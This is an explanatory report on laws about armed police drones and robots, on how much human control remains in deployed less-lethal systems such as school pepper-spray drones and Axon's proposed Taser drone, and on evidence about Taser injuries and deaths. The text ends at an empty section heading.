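California came close to banning armed robots statewide in 2024. AB 2681 would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robot fitted with a weapon, punishable by a fine of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). The robot maker Boston Dynamics was behind the bill. It passed the Assembly 71–0 and had no known opponents in June, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2681* (2024). Police groups objected only at the last minute, because the bill had no exception for them, Audacy reported.

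Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2681 in September 2024. He supported restrictions on armed robots in principle, but he wanted police to be able to keep using robots against armed and barricaded suspects. In those situations, he wrote in *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), police sometimes use "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force", either to drive the suspects into the open or to protect officers.

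This is a serious argument for letting robots carry less-lethal weapons. If a robot can put tear gas into a house, officers may not have to go in and risk a gunfight. But the argument doesn't support autonomy, since Newsom's example is a remote-controlled robot. A person also usually has time to decide whether to use force, because a barricaded suspect is staying in one place. A bill that allowed remote-controlled less-lethal weapons and banned autonomous ones would have met Newsom's stated objection, and North Dakota enacted such a rule seven months later.

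ACLU California Action (2024) called the robots "remote-controlled killing machines". Newsom was defending robots that use less-lethal force, so the two sides were largely arguing about different weapons. According to DroneXL, the bill's author, Akilah Weber, said she felt "blindsided" by the late opposition and planned to try again. Despite the veto, California police still need local approval under AB 481.

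Massachusetts is considering a much stricter law that would ban the use Newsom wanted to protect. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), or H.5444, defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten or cause "death, incapacitation or physical injury". It lists chemical irritants and kinetic impact projectiles as examples. It doesn't list Tasers, but they clearly fit the definition because they are designed to incapacitate.

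The bill treats remote-controlled and autonomous machines alike. Its definition of a "robotic device" includes flying and ground machines that act on an operator's commands, on sensor data or on both. Making, possessing or operating an armed one would carry a minimum of 18 months in custody. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue, and police would have to file quarterly reports on each use of an armed robot.

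Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. The second exception covers only the destruction of property, so it is narrower than the Daily Hampshire Gazette's summary, which said it covered "imminent threats". A robot could blow open a locked door to reach a hostage, but it could not then fire pepper balls at the hostage-taker. The Massachusetts National Guard is exempt from the whole bill, even outside military operations, so the exemption could cover Guard troops sent to control a protest.

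The House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026, and it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day. It was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The legislature's formal session ended on July 31 (Mintz, *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, 2026). The Senate can still pass the bill in an informal session until early January, but a single senator's objection can stop it, so it may well have to start again in 2027.

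Other states are divided over whether to cover police. A 2025 New York bill would ban armed robots for civilians but exempt police, while a Montana proposal would also apply to local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

### Federal law and the "deescalation" drone bills

In the United States, section 363 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the FAA's administrator authorises it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The term "dangerous weapon" comes from a criminal statute on weapons in federal buildings. It covers anything that someone uses to cause death or serious bodily injury, or that is "readily capable" of causing either.

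The test depends on what the weapon can do, so how it applies to each product is open to dispute. An impact round that can fracture a skull is likely to meet it, and pepper gel is less likely to. Section 363 does not mention autonomy and does not apply to ground robots. The FAA has generally treated flights inside buildings as outside its rules, so it is unclear whether the section covers the drones in Deltona's hallways.

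The *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (H.R. 3598), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would reaffirm section 363 but create a process for exempting some weapons from it. Within two months of the bill becoming law, the FAA would have to set up a pilot program to review how police might use "nonlethal deescalation" drones against active shooters. The program would examine how to validate the weapons, what training and safety procedures operators need, and how well the drones work indoors. After reporting to Congress, the FAA would have to start writing a rule under which it could approve such drones for police. The FAA administrator can already authorise exceptions to section 363, so the main change would be a standard process for granting them.

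Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025. Jim Justice introduced a Senate version, S. 4309, in April 2026. Its text, which the tracking site Bill Sponsor posted as *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), uses the same definitions as the House bill. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

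The bills borrow the Pentagon's definition of a nonlethal weapon almost word for word. The weapon must be designed and mainly used to incapacitate immediately while minimising lasting harm, and it must be "intended to have reversible effects". Neither condition limits how often the weapon may kill or maim. A foam round meant to leave a bruise satisfies the second condition even if it sometimes destroys an eye. The FAA could set an injury limit when it validates weapons, but the bills don't tell it to, and its expertise is in aviation rather than weapon injuries.

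The Office of Senator Jim Justice gives the Taser as its example. A Taser easily fits the definition, though another bill, H.R. 2189, addresses its status under federal gun law. Pepper gel fits less clearly. It causes pain and makes it hard to see, but some people can keep fighting or shooting, so it may not incapacitate them "immediately".

Under the bills, the permitted drones may carry nonlethal weapons "including those that may be subject to" the definition of a dangerous weapon used in section 363. The word "nonlethal" would therefore provide little assurance, because the same device could count as "nonlethal" by its design and as "readily capable" of killing by its effects.

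The limit on when police could use the drones is much tighter. An active shooter event requires someone to be killing people, or trying to, with a firearm or explosives, and that person must be someone who would remain a threat to life "absent an immediate use of force". A gunman moving through a school would qualify. A man with a knife would not, and Newsom's barricaded suspect probably would not unless he was still shooting. Justice's office also mentions hostage events, but a hostage-taker who is not trying to kill anyone does not clearly meet the definition. Police could not use the exemption for crowd control.

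Neither bill requires a human to fire the weapon. Both refer to operators, training and drones "operated by law enforcement", which implies that people will be involved. But an officer could launch a drone that then selects and shocks someone by itself, and the drone would arguably still be operated by law enforcement. The bills also allow "targeting sensors" without specifying what those sensors may do. The FAA could require human firing in its safety procedures or leave the matter to each police department. Congress could settle this by adding North Dakota's condition that the weapon "cannot be activated autonomously".

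### Canada's test of possible injury

Canada also regulates armed drones through aviation law, but with a lower threshold of harm. Its regulations forbid a pilot to fly a drone whose payload could injure people, unless the operator has a special flight operations certificate from Transport Canada, the federal transport department. Separate clauses cover explosives and weapons designed for war.

Under this rule, a police force that wanted to fly a drone with pepper gel would need a certificate because the gel could hurt someone, even if it is non-lethal or rarely causes serious injury. Transport Canada can grant the certificate, so the rule is not a ban. Officials could require that a human fire the gel as a condition of approval, but the payload rule does not require them to. Like Illinois's law, the rule does not apply to ground robots.

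### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's proposals

Guariglia (2026) wrote for the EFF on November 30, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that many American lawmakers and residents are realising that no law protects them from armed police drones and robots. Illinois and North Dakota do have laws that offer some protection, but most states have nothing comparable. EFF had argued in June that whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on legislation. It pointed to Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, whose chief executive had just said the company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its products.

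Besides less-lethal weapons, EFF wants laws to forbid "kinetic strikes" by drones and robots, which would cover the ramming that Blad described. Illinois's law concerns weapons that police put on a drone, and the Massachusetts bill concerns robots "equipped or mounted with a weapon", so both might fail to cover a drone that flies into someone at high speed. EFF also wants cities and states not to buy armed machines. A department that already owns an armed robot needs only a new policy to use it, but one that doesn't must also seek funding, usually in public.

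A complete ban on armed police drones and robots makes a separate rule on autonomy unnecessary, but only if it passes and isn't later weakened or repealed. California's bill failed because Newsom wanted an exception for less-lethal robots. If legislators add such an exception to a ban that doesn't mention autonomy, they may exempt autonomous weapons along with the remote-controlled ones they had in mind. To prevent this, a bill could ban armed machines and require that any weapon exempted, now or later, stay under a human's direct control.

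## How much do humans still decide in less-lethal machines now in use?

As far as public accounts show, a human still decides when to fire the armed drones and robotic mounts that schools, police and soldiers have recently put in place. Software already helps with earlier steps, such as spotting a possible gun on a camera or keeping a weapon pointed at a moving person. Companies have also advertised machines that would fire at people by themselves, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used one.

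The table splits the use of force into five steps. Identifying means working out who is involved and what they are doing. Checking the result determines whether the machine fires again and whether anyone calls an ambulance.

| System | Detect | Identify | Decide | Fire | Check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus Guardian Angel school drones (installed, no known use in an attack) | School staff or gun-detection software | Remote team, through cameras | Human, though accounts differ on who | Pilot | Remote team, through cameras |
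| Axon's Taser drone (proposed in 2022, then paused) | People, cameras and other sensors | Operator | Operator | Operator, with software helping to aim | Operator, and later an oversight committee |
| Israeli and Indian tear-gas drones (used on crowds) | Police or soldiers | Pilot, who sees a crowd more than individuals | Police or soldiers | Pilot | Pilot, through a camera |
| Smart Shooter mounts in the West Bank (installed, reportedly used) | Soldier, with software | Soldier, while software tracks the target | Soldier | Soldier, by remote control | Soldier, through a camera |
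| PaintCam Eve home camera (advertised in 2024) | Software | Software, by face recognition | Software or the owner | Machine | Owner, by phone |
| German tear-gas barrier (described to the UN in 2014) | Sensor | Nobody | Machine, by a preset rule | Machine | Unclear |

### The school drones

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes and operates the drones at Deltona High School under the name Campus Guardian Angel. Staff can call out the drones, but the county's schools also have an AI gun-detection system, which can alert the company before anyone presses a panic button. The system supplies "a location and a picture of the guy", Bill King, the company's chief tactical officer, said in ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026). When the alert comes from this system, software both detects the gun and proposes an identification.

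Gun-detection software in other districts has missed a real gun and mistaken an empty bag of chips for one, according to Von Quednow, in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*. SDM reported that one vendor, ZeroEyes, has its own analysts verify each detection, which the company says takes three to five seconds. It is unclear whether anyone verifies the Deltona alerts before they reach Austin.

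According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*, the company's staff can investigate an alert while they activate the drones. Launching early saves time, and the launch itself doesn't hurt anyone. But staff may still be checking whether the threat is real when drones carrying pepper gel are already in flight.

Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes four pilots working in a team of 11. One person tracks the threat, a commander directs the pilots towards it, another chooses which camera views to share with police, and others talk to teachers, students and parents. The team works about a thousand miles from Deltona, using live video and a three-dimensional model of the school.

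Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, described the sequence of force in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025). The drones sound a siren and the team orders the person to drop the gun and lie down. If the person doesn't surrender, the drones use pepper spray. If that fails, the operator can fly them into the person at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compared to being hit with a baseball bat. According to Police1, he told Texas lawmakers that such a hit "is less lethal, but it will cause significant injury" and that the company would send several waves of drones until the person was incapacitated or police arrived.

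Pilots can take these steps quickly. King told ClickOrlando that if they came round a corner and found someone firing into classrooms, they would need to "escalate a lot faster". So a human makes the decision, but may have only a second or two of video to base it on.

Accounts also differ on which human decides. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn officer of the school district may authorise force. Other accounts describe the pilots' steps without mentioning an officer. heise online's *Campus Guardian Angel wants to deploy pepper spray drones at US schools* reported that the company was still settling who would take responsibility, and that it could be private security guards or sworn police officers working for the company. Georgia plans to test the drones in schools both with and without their own police officers. If the rule reported by The Washington Times applies in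 schools without one, an officer elsewhere will have to authorise the pepper gel within seconds, probably from the same video the pilot sees.

Mithril also decides which emergencies justify sending the drones. Marston said the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. The bills in Congress would give police drones a narrower role than this.

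### Where the school drones are, and whether they work

Fewer schools have working drones than some early reports suggested. In November 2025, The Washington Times described a trial with 500 drones at dozens of schools in three states and the District of Columbia. But in July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Deltona had been the first campus to install the system, at the end of the previous school year. Much of the earlier activity seems to have been demonstrations. The Texas Tribune reported that the company had held 25 by early 2026, about half of them in Texas schools. One Texas district, Boerne, was testing the drones but had no contract to install them.

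At least nine schools were due to have drones in the 2026–27 school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. In August, WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that the three Florida schools expected to finish installation by the fall. Deltona had 13 boxes of three drones each, in places like the cafeteria, gym and auditorium, because the company had chosen to protect a few strategic locations rather than the whole school. Florida has since paid for drones in three more districts. Georgia had not chosen its five schools by July. John Adams Academy, the Colorado charter school, was paying for its own drones and was due to receive them in August.

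In mid-October, Roebuck was still describing Deltona as the first high school to try the idea, and no public report shows the drones being used against a real attacker at any school. The evidence that they work therefore comes from exercises. In an early one, three special forces soldiers played the attackers, and Marston told Government Technology that waves of cheap drones had overwhelmed them. The exercise is some evidence that a small drone can disrupt a skilled gunman, but it provides little evidence about whether the pilots can find the right person in a building full of running teenagers, because the company ran the test and knew there would be attackers.

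Marston has said he would like a broader study in a peer-reviewed journal, and his company has applied for grants to pay for one, according to Von Quednow. Florida's own review will count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. None of those measures would show how often a pilot picks the wrong target. A shooting at any one school is so unlikely that the review may well end without any real use of force to examine. Drills with unarmed students, plain-clothes officers and false alarms would be more informative.

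The drones also depend on people inside the school. Blad reported that the drones can't fly through closed doors, so someone has to open a door unless the drones can break a window. Several teachers may press their buttons at once from different rooms, which makes it harder for the team in Austin to locate the attacker.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a similar machine in June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It planned to put a small Taser on a drone that could incapacitate an attacker within 60 seconds. In a press release reprinted by UAS Vision, Axon promised a proof of concept in 2023 and a finished product in 2024. An authorised human operator who had accepted "legal and moral responsibility" would make every decision to use force, while Axon's "targeting algorithms" would help the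 operator aim.

At that point, Axon had only made computer renderings and run an internal test of whether a flying drone could fire Taser darts, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

Axon's AI ethics board, an outside panel of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers, had spent more than a year considering an earlier proposal for a police trial of Taser drones. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. The board had never considered drones stationed in schools, and nine of its 12 members resigned after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to stationing armed drones at places likely to be attacked and surrounding those places with live-streaming cameras.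 Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, had by then paused the project.

The dispute was mostly about surveillance, misuse and Axon ignoring its advisers, since the company had already promised that a human would decide. Even so, the former board members thought that promise should be a firm rule, and in a report the following January they recommended that drones never use force autonomously, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). They also warned that remote operators see people as figures on a screen, and that people may feel less responsible for a decision made by a team. Mithril's 11-person team might catch a mistake that a lone pilot would miss, but its members could also feel less responsible for the decision.

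Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, describes an imaginary attack on a daycare centre in which a human might contribute little. In The Markup's account of the scenario, software detects gunfire, works out the direction and releases a drone from its mount within a second. Software on the drone looks for muzzle flashes, and police then fire the Taser remotely. The whole sequence takes about two seconds, which leaves an officer perhaps one second to look at the picture, decide that the software has found the gunman and fire. The officer could stop an obvious mistake, such as a drone pointing at a toddler, but could hardly investigate whether an adult with a gun was the attacker or a guard.

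Since the pause, Axon has continued to pursue the idea but has not announced a product. At a conference it held in Las Vegas in early 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. That April, the company said it saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", though the work was "still in early concept". In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring a Taser drone but had nothing for sale.

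Axon has not softened its stated position on autonomy. *Innovating Responsibly*, its statement of design principles, supports putting less-lethal weapons on remotely operated vehicles but says that robots should never make autonomous decisions about force. This commitment is voluntary, and Axon could change it.

In November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, the drone maker that recently changed its position on arming its products, and become its exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The companies presented the deal as a way to expand their service of sending drones to emergencies as first responders. Axon would now have far less trouble finding an aircraft for a Taser drone than it did in 2022,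 though the deal is not evidence that one is coming.

### Tear-gas drones and the West Bank gun mounts

Police and soldiers have used less-lethal drones on crowds for years. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters near the Gaza fence in 2018, and Israeli police dropped it from a drone at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem in April 2022. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers trying to march to Delhi.

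Accounts of these drones describe remote control, so a human performs all five steps. But the pilot's decision is cruder than the one in a school hallway. The pilot chooses where and when to drop a canister, and the wind affects who breathes the gas. Nobody identifies each person underneath or judges whether that person has done anything to justify force. The pilot can still notice that a crowd has started to leave or that its exit is blocked, if the camera shows it and the pilot is watching.

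Software plays a larger role in the robotic mounts in the West Bank. In September 2022, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had installed one above a checkpoint in Hebron. The mount, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing the remote use of approved crowd-control weapons and would not use the mount for live fire. Two months later, the Associated Press reported similar mounts on a tower above the al-Aroub refugee camp. Witnesses said the mounts had fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at young protesters.

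A soldier controls these mounts from a distance, and their software tracks targets. They are semi-autonomous if the soldier chooses the target and orders each shot. Smart Shooter's rifle sights also control when the gun fires. After a soldier marks a target and squeezes the trigger, the sight delays the shot until its software calculates that the bullet will hit. It is unclear whether the Hebron mount worked the same way. If it did, the soldier would have decided whom to shoot, but the software would have controlled exactly when the mount fired, and the person targeted could have raised their hands after the order to fire but before the shot.

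### Machines advertised as firing by themselves

PaintCam Eve comes closest to an autonomous less-lethal weapon for the home. The Slovenian company OZ-IT announced it in April 2024 as a security camera that could shoot paintballs or tear-gas pellets at intruders. According to the company, the camera would use face recognition to tell the household from strangers, warn an unknown person to leave and then open fire, with or without the owner's involvement. OZ-IT promoted it with a video and a crowdfunding campaign, but these don't establish that the camera worked as described or that it has ever shot an intruder.

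Even if it worked as described, the camera would not identify a threat in the legal sense. Face recognition can establish that someone is not on the owner's list, but neither is a harmless visitor such as a neighbour's child looking for a ball.

In the 2000s, a Samsung company developed the SGR-A1, a military sentry gun for South Korea's border with the North. Descriptions of it mention rubber bullets as an alternative to its machine gun. Reports differed on whether it could fire without a soldier's approval, and a company spokesman said in 2010 that it could not. Some reports therefore raised the possibility that it could fire rubber bullets autonomously, but there is no documented case of it doing so.

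The German tear-gas barrier that Heyns described to the United Nations is better evidence that such machines can work. It didn't need to recognise a face or a gun, and it could not have detected whether an intruder had understood its warning.

### New technology or a software setting?

The Super aEgis II, another South Korean sentry gun, shows how small the change can be. It is a lethal weapon that can find and track people at long range. Its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, and that the company added safeguards because customers feared the gun might make a mistake. The safeguards required an operator to enter a password and give the order to shoot. A future customer could ask DoDAAM to remove them and restore automatic fire.

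Removing the human operator from a fixed-mount weapon that already detects and tracks people may require little more than a software change. The same may be true of a tear-gas drone, since farmers already use drones that fly a planned route and spray chemicals at preset coordinates. A police force could use this existing technology to release gas over a square at a set time, but the drone could not detect whether the demonstration there had already ended.

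The school drones would take more work to automate because they have to fly fast through hallways, around corners and past fleeing students. Mithril hires drone racers to fly them, but human pilots' advantage over software is shrinking. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. A race course has marked gates and no fleeing students, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a school, but Mithril already has a digital model of each building and its drones carry cameras.

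The pilots and officers also have tasks that would be much harder to automate than flying. They have to distinguish the attacker from a plain-clothes officer, recognise a surrender and stop when the person is no longer dangerous. Jonathan Thompson, the head of the National Sheriffs' Association, told The Washington Times that there is a fine line between someone trying to do harm and someone likely to, and that "it takes professionals to know the difference". A buyer can switch off the requirement for human approval whether or not the software can do these tasks.

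Marston and Smith both compare their drones to fire sprinklers. Heat opens a sprinkler's valve without any human decision, and if the sprinkler goes off by mistake, people get wet. The comparison suits how fast and widespread both men want their drones to be, but it fits badly with their companies' reliance on a person to decide.

Axon's 2022 design would have combined sensors to detect an attack, a drone already in the building, software to help aim the drone's Taser and an operator to fire it. If the software could lock on to a person without help, an update that let it also send the firing command would have removed the operator without changing how the drone looked.

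## How often do Tasers kill or seriously injure people?

Tasers rarely kill people, but the exact rate is unknown because no one keeps a reliable count of deaths or uses. The available American figures suggest, very roughly, that a Taser contributes to a death once in every 4,000 to 20,000 uses. Serious injuries are more common, at about 1 in 400 uses in the best-known field study. Tasers also fail to stop people between a fifth and nearly half of the time, which can lead officers to shock someone repeatedly or reach for a gun.

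### How a Taser works

The National Institute of Justice's *Study of Deaths Following Electro Muscular Disruption* (2011), from the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes the X26, a model popular with police for years. The X26 sends 19 electrical pulses a second through wires to its two probes, each lasting about a ten-thousandth of a second. One pull of the trigger starts a standard five-second cycle of about 95 pulses. The officer can cut the cycle short with the safety switch, extend it by holding the trigger down, or start another by pulling it again.

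A Taser uses its famous 50,000 volts to make the current jump a gap, such as the one between a probe stuck in a jacket and the skin underneath. Once current flows through the body, the X26's voltage drops to about 1,200. The electric charge in each pulse is a better guide than voltage to the weapon's effect on nerves. A single X26 pulse delivers about 100 microcoulombs. When an engineer gave volunteers brief pulses on the forearm, they felt pain at 0.5 microcoulombs and could not tolerate 1 microcoulomb.

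A Taser's probes have to land far apart to lock up someone's muscles, because the current runs between them and a wider gap puts more muscle in its path. Axon recommends a gap of at least 12 inches, according to *When Tasers Fail*, an APM Reports investigation (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019). The X26 model fires its lower probe eight degrees below the upper one, so the gap grows by about a foot for every seven feet the probes travel. If both probes hit far enough apart, the person usually falls and can't put out a hand to break the fall.

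When an officer presses a Taser against the body, which police call a drive stun, the electrodes are too close together for the current to spread. The person can still move, so a drive stun works only if the pain makes them obey. Someone who is psychotic, heavily drugged or terrified may not.

A person's strength returns as soon as the Taser's five-second cycle ends. The cycle is meant to give officers time to apply handcuffs, so someone has to be nearby. This is a problem for a Taser drone, which might reach a suspect long before any officer does. If the nearest officer were a minute away, keeping the suspect on the ground would take 12 standard cycles. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, tested long shocks from the newer Taser 10 on volunteers, partly because they thought use from drones might require prolonged exposure. In 2019,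 Gilbert and his co-authors had identified Jeffrey Ho as Axon's medical director.

### How people get hurt

Tasers work by locking up a person's muscles, which is also dangerous because the person can't break their fall. In a case like Heyns's example of someone standing on a wall, a police officer in Georgia shocked an unarmed man who had run from a traffic stop and climbed an eight-foot wall. The man fell, broke his neck and died (Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, 2024, *In Hundreds of Deadly Police Encounters, Officers Broke Multiple Safety Guidelines*). A fall on level ground can also kill. *Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them* (Dunklin, Foley and colleagues, 2024) describes the death of Stanley Downen, a 77-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, who hit his head on the pavement after an officer shocked him outside his veterans' home in Montana.

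The probes themselves can cause serious injuries, depending on where they hit. The National Institute of Justice lists a perforated throat and loss of sight from a probe in the eye. *Intracranial Penetrating Taser Dart Injury* (Riba, Samones and Dukes, 2025) describes a 52-year-old man with a probe through the front of his skull. He left the hospital before surgery and later said the probe had been removed elsewhere without complications.

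A Taser's sparks can ignite petrol, aerosols or the flammable propellant in some pepper sprays, so an officer or machine that uses both weapons could set the spray on fire. Someone shocked in water can lose muscle control and drown.

Repeated or long shocks are another concern. In 2011 the Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, recommended limiting total exposure to 15 seconds, or three standard cycles. Seewer and his colleagues found that officers exceeded three shocks or 15 seconds in at least 180 of 538 deadly encounters that involved Tasers. In Wilson, Oklahoma, two officers shocked a naked man in a ditch 53 times, for a total of almost four minutes, and a court convicted both officers of murder.

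It is hard to tell how much of the danger of repeated or prolonged shocks comes from the extra electricity. Officers give more shocks to people who keep struggling, and those people are often on drugs, ill or exhausted. Officers also often hold them face down, which can restrict breathing and strain the heart. The National Institute of Justice found that most deaths after Taser use involved multiple or prolonged shocks, but described the risks of those shocks as unknown.

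### What 1,200 uses can and cannot show

In the best-known field study, *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons*, Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues (2009) tracked every use of these weapons against a criminal suspect at six American police agencies over three years. Tracking every use avoids a common problem, in which researchers hear about the worst cases and miss the uneventful ones. Doctors reviewed the police and medical records of all 1,201 people.

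Of these, 1,198 had mild injuries or none, and most of the mild injuries were puncture wounds from the probes. The other three, or 0.25%, had significant injuries: two head injuries from falls and one case of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the study's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.07% to 0.7%, or about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 140.

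Two more people died in police custody. Both had struggled intensely with officers, and they collapsed 5 and 20 minutes after the shocks. One had an enlarged heart and cocaine in his blood, and the other had taken antipsychotic drugs. Medical examiners found that the Taser had not caused or contributed to either death.

If the examiners were right, the study recorded about 1,200 uses and no deaths caused by a Taser. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a risk of death slightly below 1 in 400 per use. Suppose each use carries the same risk of death, *p*. The chance of no deaths in 1,200 uses is then (1 − *p*)^1,200, which is about 5% if *p* is 1 in 400. If the risk were higher, the result would be even less likely. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that *n* uses without a death rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 3/*n*.

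The study does not rule out lower risks, some of which would still mean many deaths across a country. The last column of the table assumes 250,000 Taser uses a year in the United States, an estimate from *TASER Electronic Control Devices and Cardiac Arrests* (Kroll, Lakkireddy and colleagues, 2014).

| True risk of death per use | Chance of no deaths in 1,200 uses | Expected deaths in 250,000 uses |
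|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 5% | 625 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 250 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 74% | 63 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 94% | 13 |

To rule out a risk of death above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 Taser uses without a death. The six agencies in the study would take 75 years to reach that number at the rate they used Tasers during the study.

The National Institute of Justice's expert panel tried to get around the problem by combining field studies with laboratory research and case reviews. The panel, which included Bozeman, excluded anyone who had worked as a litigation consultant for or against the manufacturers. It met nine times over three years and considered nearly 300 deaths, though it had detailed records for only 22.

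The panel put the risk of death in an incident involving a Taser at less than 0.25%. That figure covers everyone who died after a shock, whatever the cause, and the panel thought the Taser played no part in most of those deaths. The panel based the figure on Bozeman's study, in which two of 1,201 people died (0.17%). The study also reports a figure of 0.25%, but that is the rate of significant injury.

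The panel also found no conclusive evidence that short exposure carries a high risk of serious injury or death in "healthy, normal, nonstressed, nonintoxicated persons", but police seldom need to shock people who fit that description.

Later reviews have not settled the rate of serious injury. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, found 19 field studies of police force. The share of people injured after Taser use ranged from 0 to 75.6%, with a weighted average of 24.5%. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how researchers and police defined an injury. Two studies explicitly left out probe puncture wounds, and most others did not make clear whether they counted them. When officers used several kinds of force on one person, some records attributed the injury to every kind used.

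Too few studies reported serious injuries for the review to calculate a separate rate for them. It found that Tasers had a lower average injury rate than batons, police dogs or physical force, but a higher one than pepper spray. These differences may partly reflect the situations in which officers use each type of force, since they may use a dog on a fleeing burglar and pepper spray on a drunk person. *Removal of an Embedded Taser Probe in the Glans Penis* (2026), a case report, gives an estimate of 0.25% to 1% for emergency visits or hospital stays, similar to the figures from 2009.

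### The argument over the heart

The manufacturer accepts that people have died from falls and fires after Taser shocks, but it has long denied that the electricity itself kills. The main medical dispute is about whether the pulses can take over the heartbeat, as a pacemaker does. Cardiologists call this "capture." If the heart beats too fast as a result, it may go into ventricular fibrillation, in which it quivers without pumping blood and the person dies within minutes unless someone restores a normal rhythm.

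Researchers have used Tasers to produce capture, in which the electrical pulses take over the heart's rhythm, in pigs with probes on either side of the heart. In some of the pigs, the abnormal rhythm continued after the shock ended and killed the animal. Studies of human volunteers have mostly found no capture, but researchers usually attached the wires with clips, which typically deliver less energy than probes under the skin, and often placed them away from the chest. Nielsen and his colleagues also note that manufacturers funded several of the volunteer studies.

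In *Sudden cardiac arrest and death following application of shocks from a TASER* (2012), the American cardiologist Douglas Zipes examined eight cases in which someone lost consciousness after being shocked with a Taser X26 during an arrest. He used police and medical records, data stored in the weapons, heart recordings and autopsies, where they were available. He concluded that the shocks could take over the heart's rhythm and cause cardiac arrest. *Taser voltage enough to kill* (2012) reports his disclosure that he had been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs in such cases.

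Mark Kroll, who led the reply, had a financial interest on the other side because he sat on the board of Taser International (now Axon). Kroll and colleagues argued that some people die after violent struggles with police even when no Taser is used, so some deaths will inevitably follow Taser shocks by coincidence. They estimated that about 1 in 4,000 Taser uses was followed by an arrest-related death, compared with about 1 in 1,000 police encounters involving force. The comparison does not prove that Tasers made encounters safer, since officers use different kinds of force on different people.

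The timing and type of a collapse can help show whether a Taser shock caused it. Electrically induced fibrillation should usually make someone collapse within seconds. The National Institute of Justice cited a review of people who collapsed within 15 minutes of a shock, 56 of whom had a recorded heart rhythm. Only four were in fibrillation, and only one of those had collapsed within a minute. This suggests direct electrocution of the heart explains few deaths. However, untreated fibrillation decays into a flat line, so a late recording can miss it. Zipes (2014) pointed to significant delays in two of his own cases.

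The two sides were partly answering different questions. If even one of Zipes's eight cases is right, a Taser can stop a heart, but the cases were selected, so they can't show how often this happens. Kroll's low death rate doesn't rule out rare deaths. The National Institute of Justice had already called rare cardiac deaths plausible but unproven. *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)*, a 2024 review by the German cardiologists Ackmann and Steven, likewise found that Tasers have a good safety record overall but can occasionally have life-threatening effects.

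There is less evidence about people who are already ill. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, found that a Taser had rarely been documented as the only cause of a death, but concluded that nobody had shown Tasers were safe to use on vulnerable people.

Axon has reduced the risk in at least two ways. In 2009 it began advising police to aim at the back or abdomen rather than the chest where possible, though its main reason, according to a company memo, was protection against lawsuits. That year it also began releasing models with about half the X26's electrical charge. The advice about aim helps only if the person firing can and does follow it, and Seewer and his colleagues still found more than 100 people who had died after shocks to the chest, head, neck or genitals.

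### Counting the deaths

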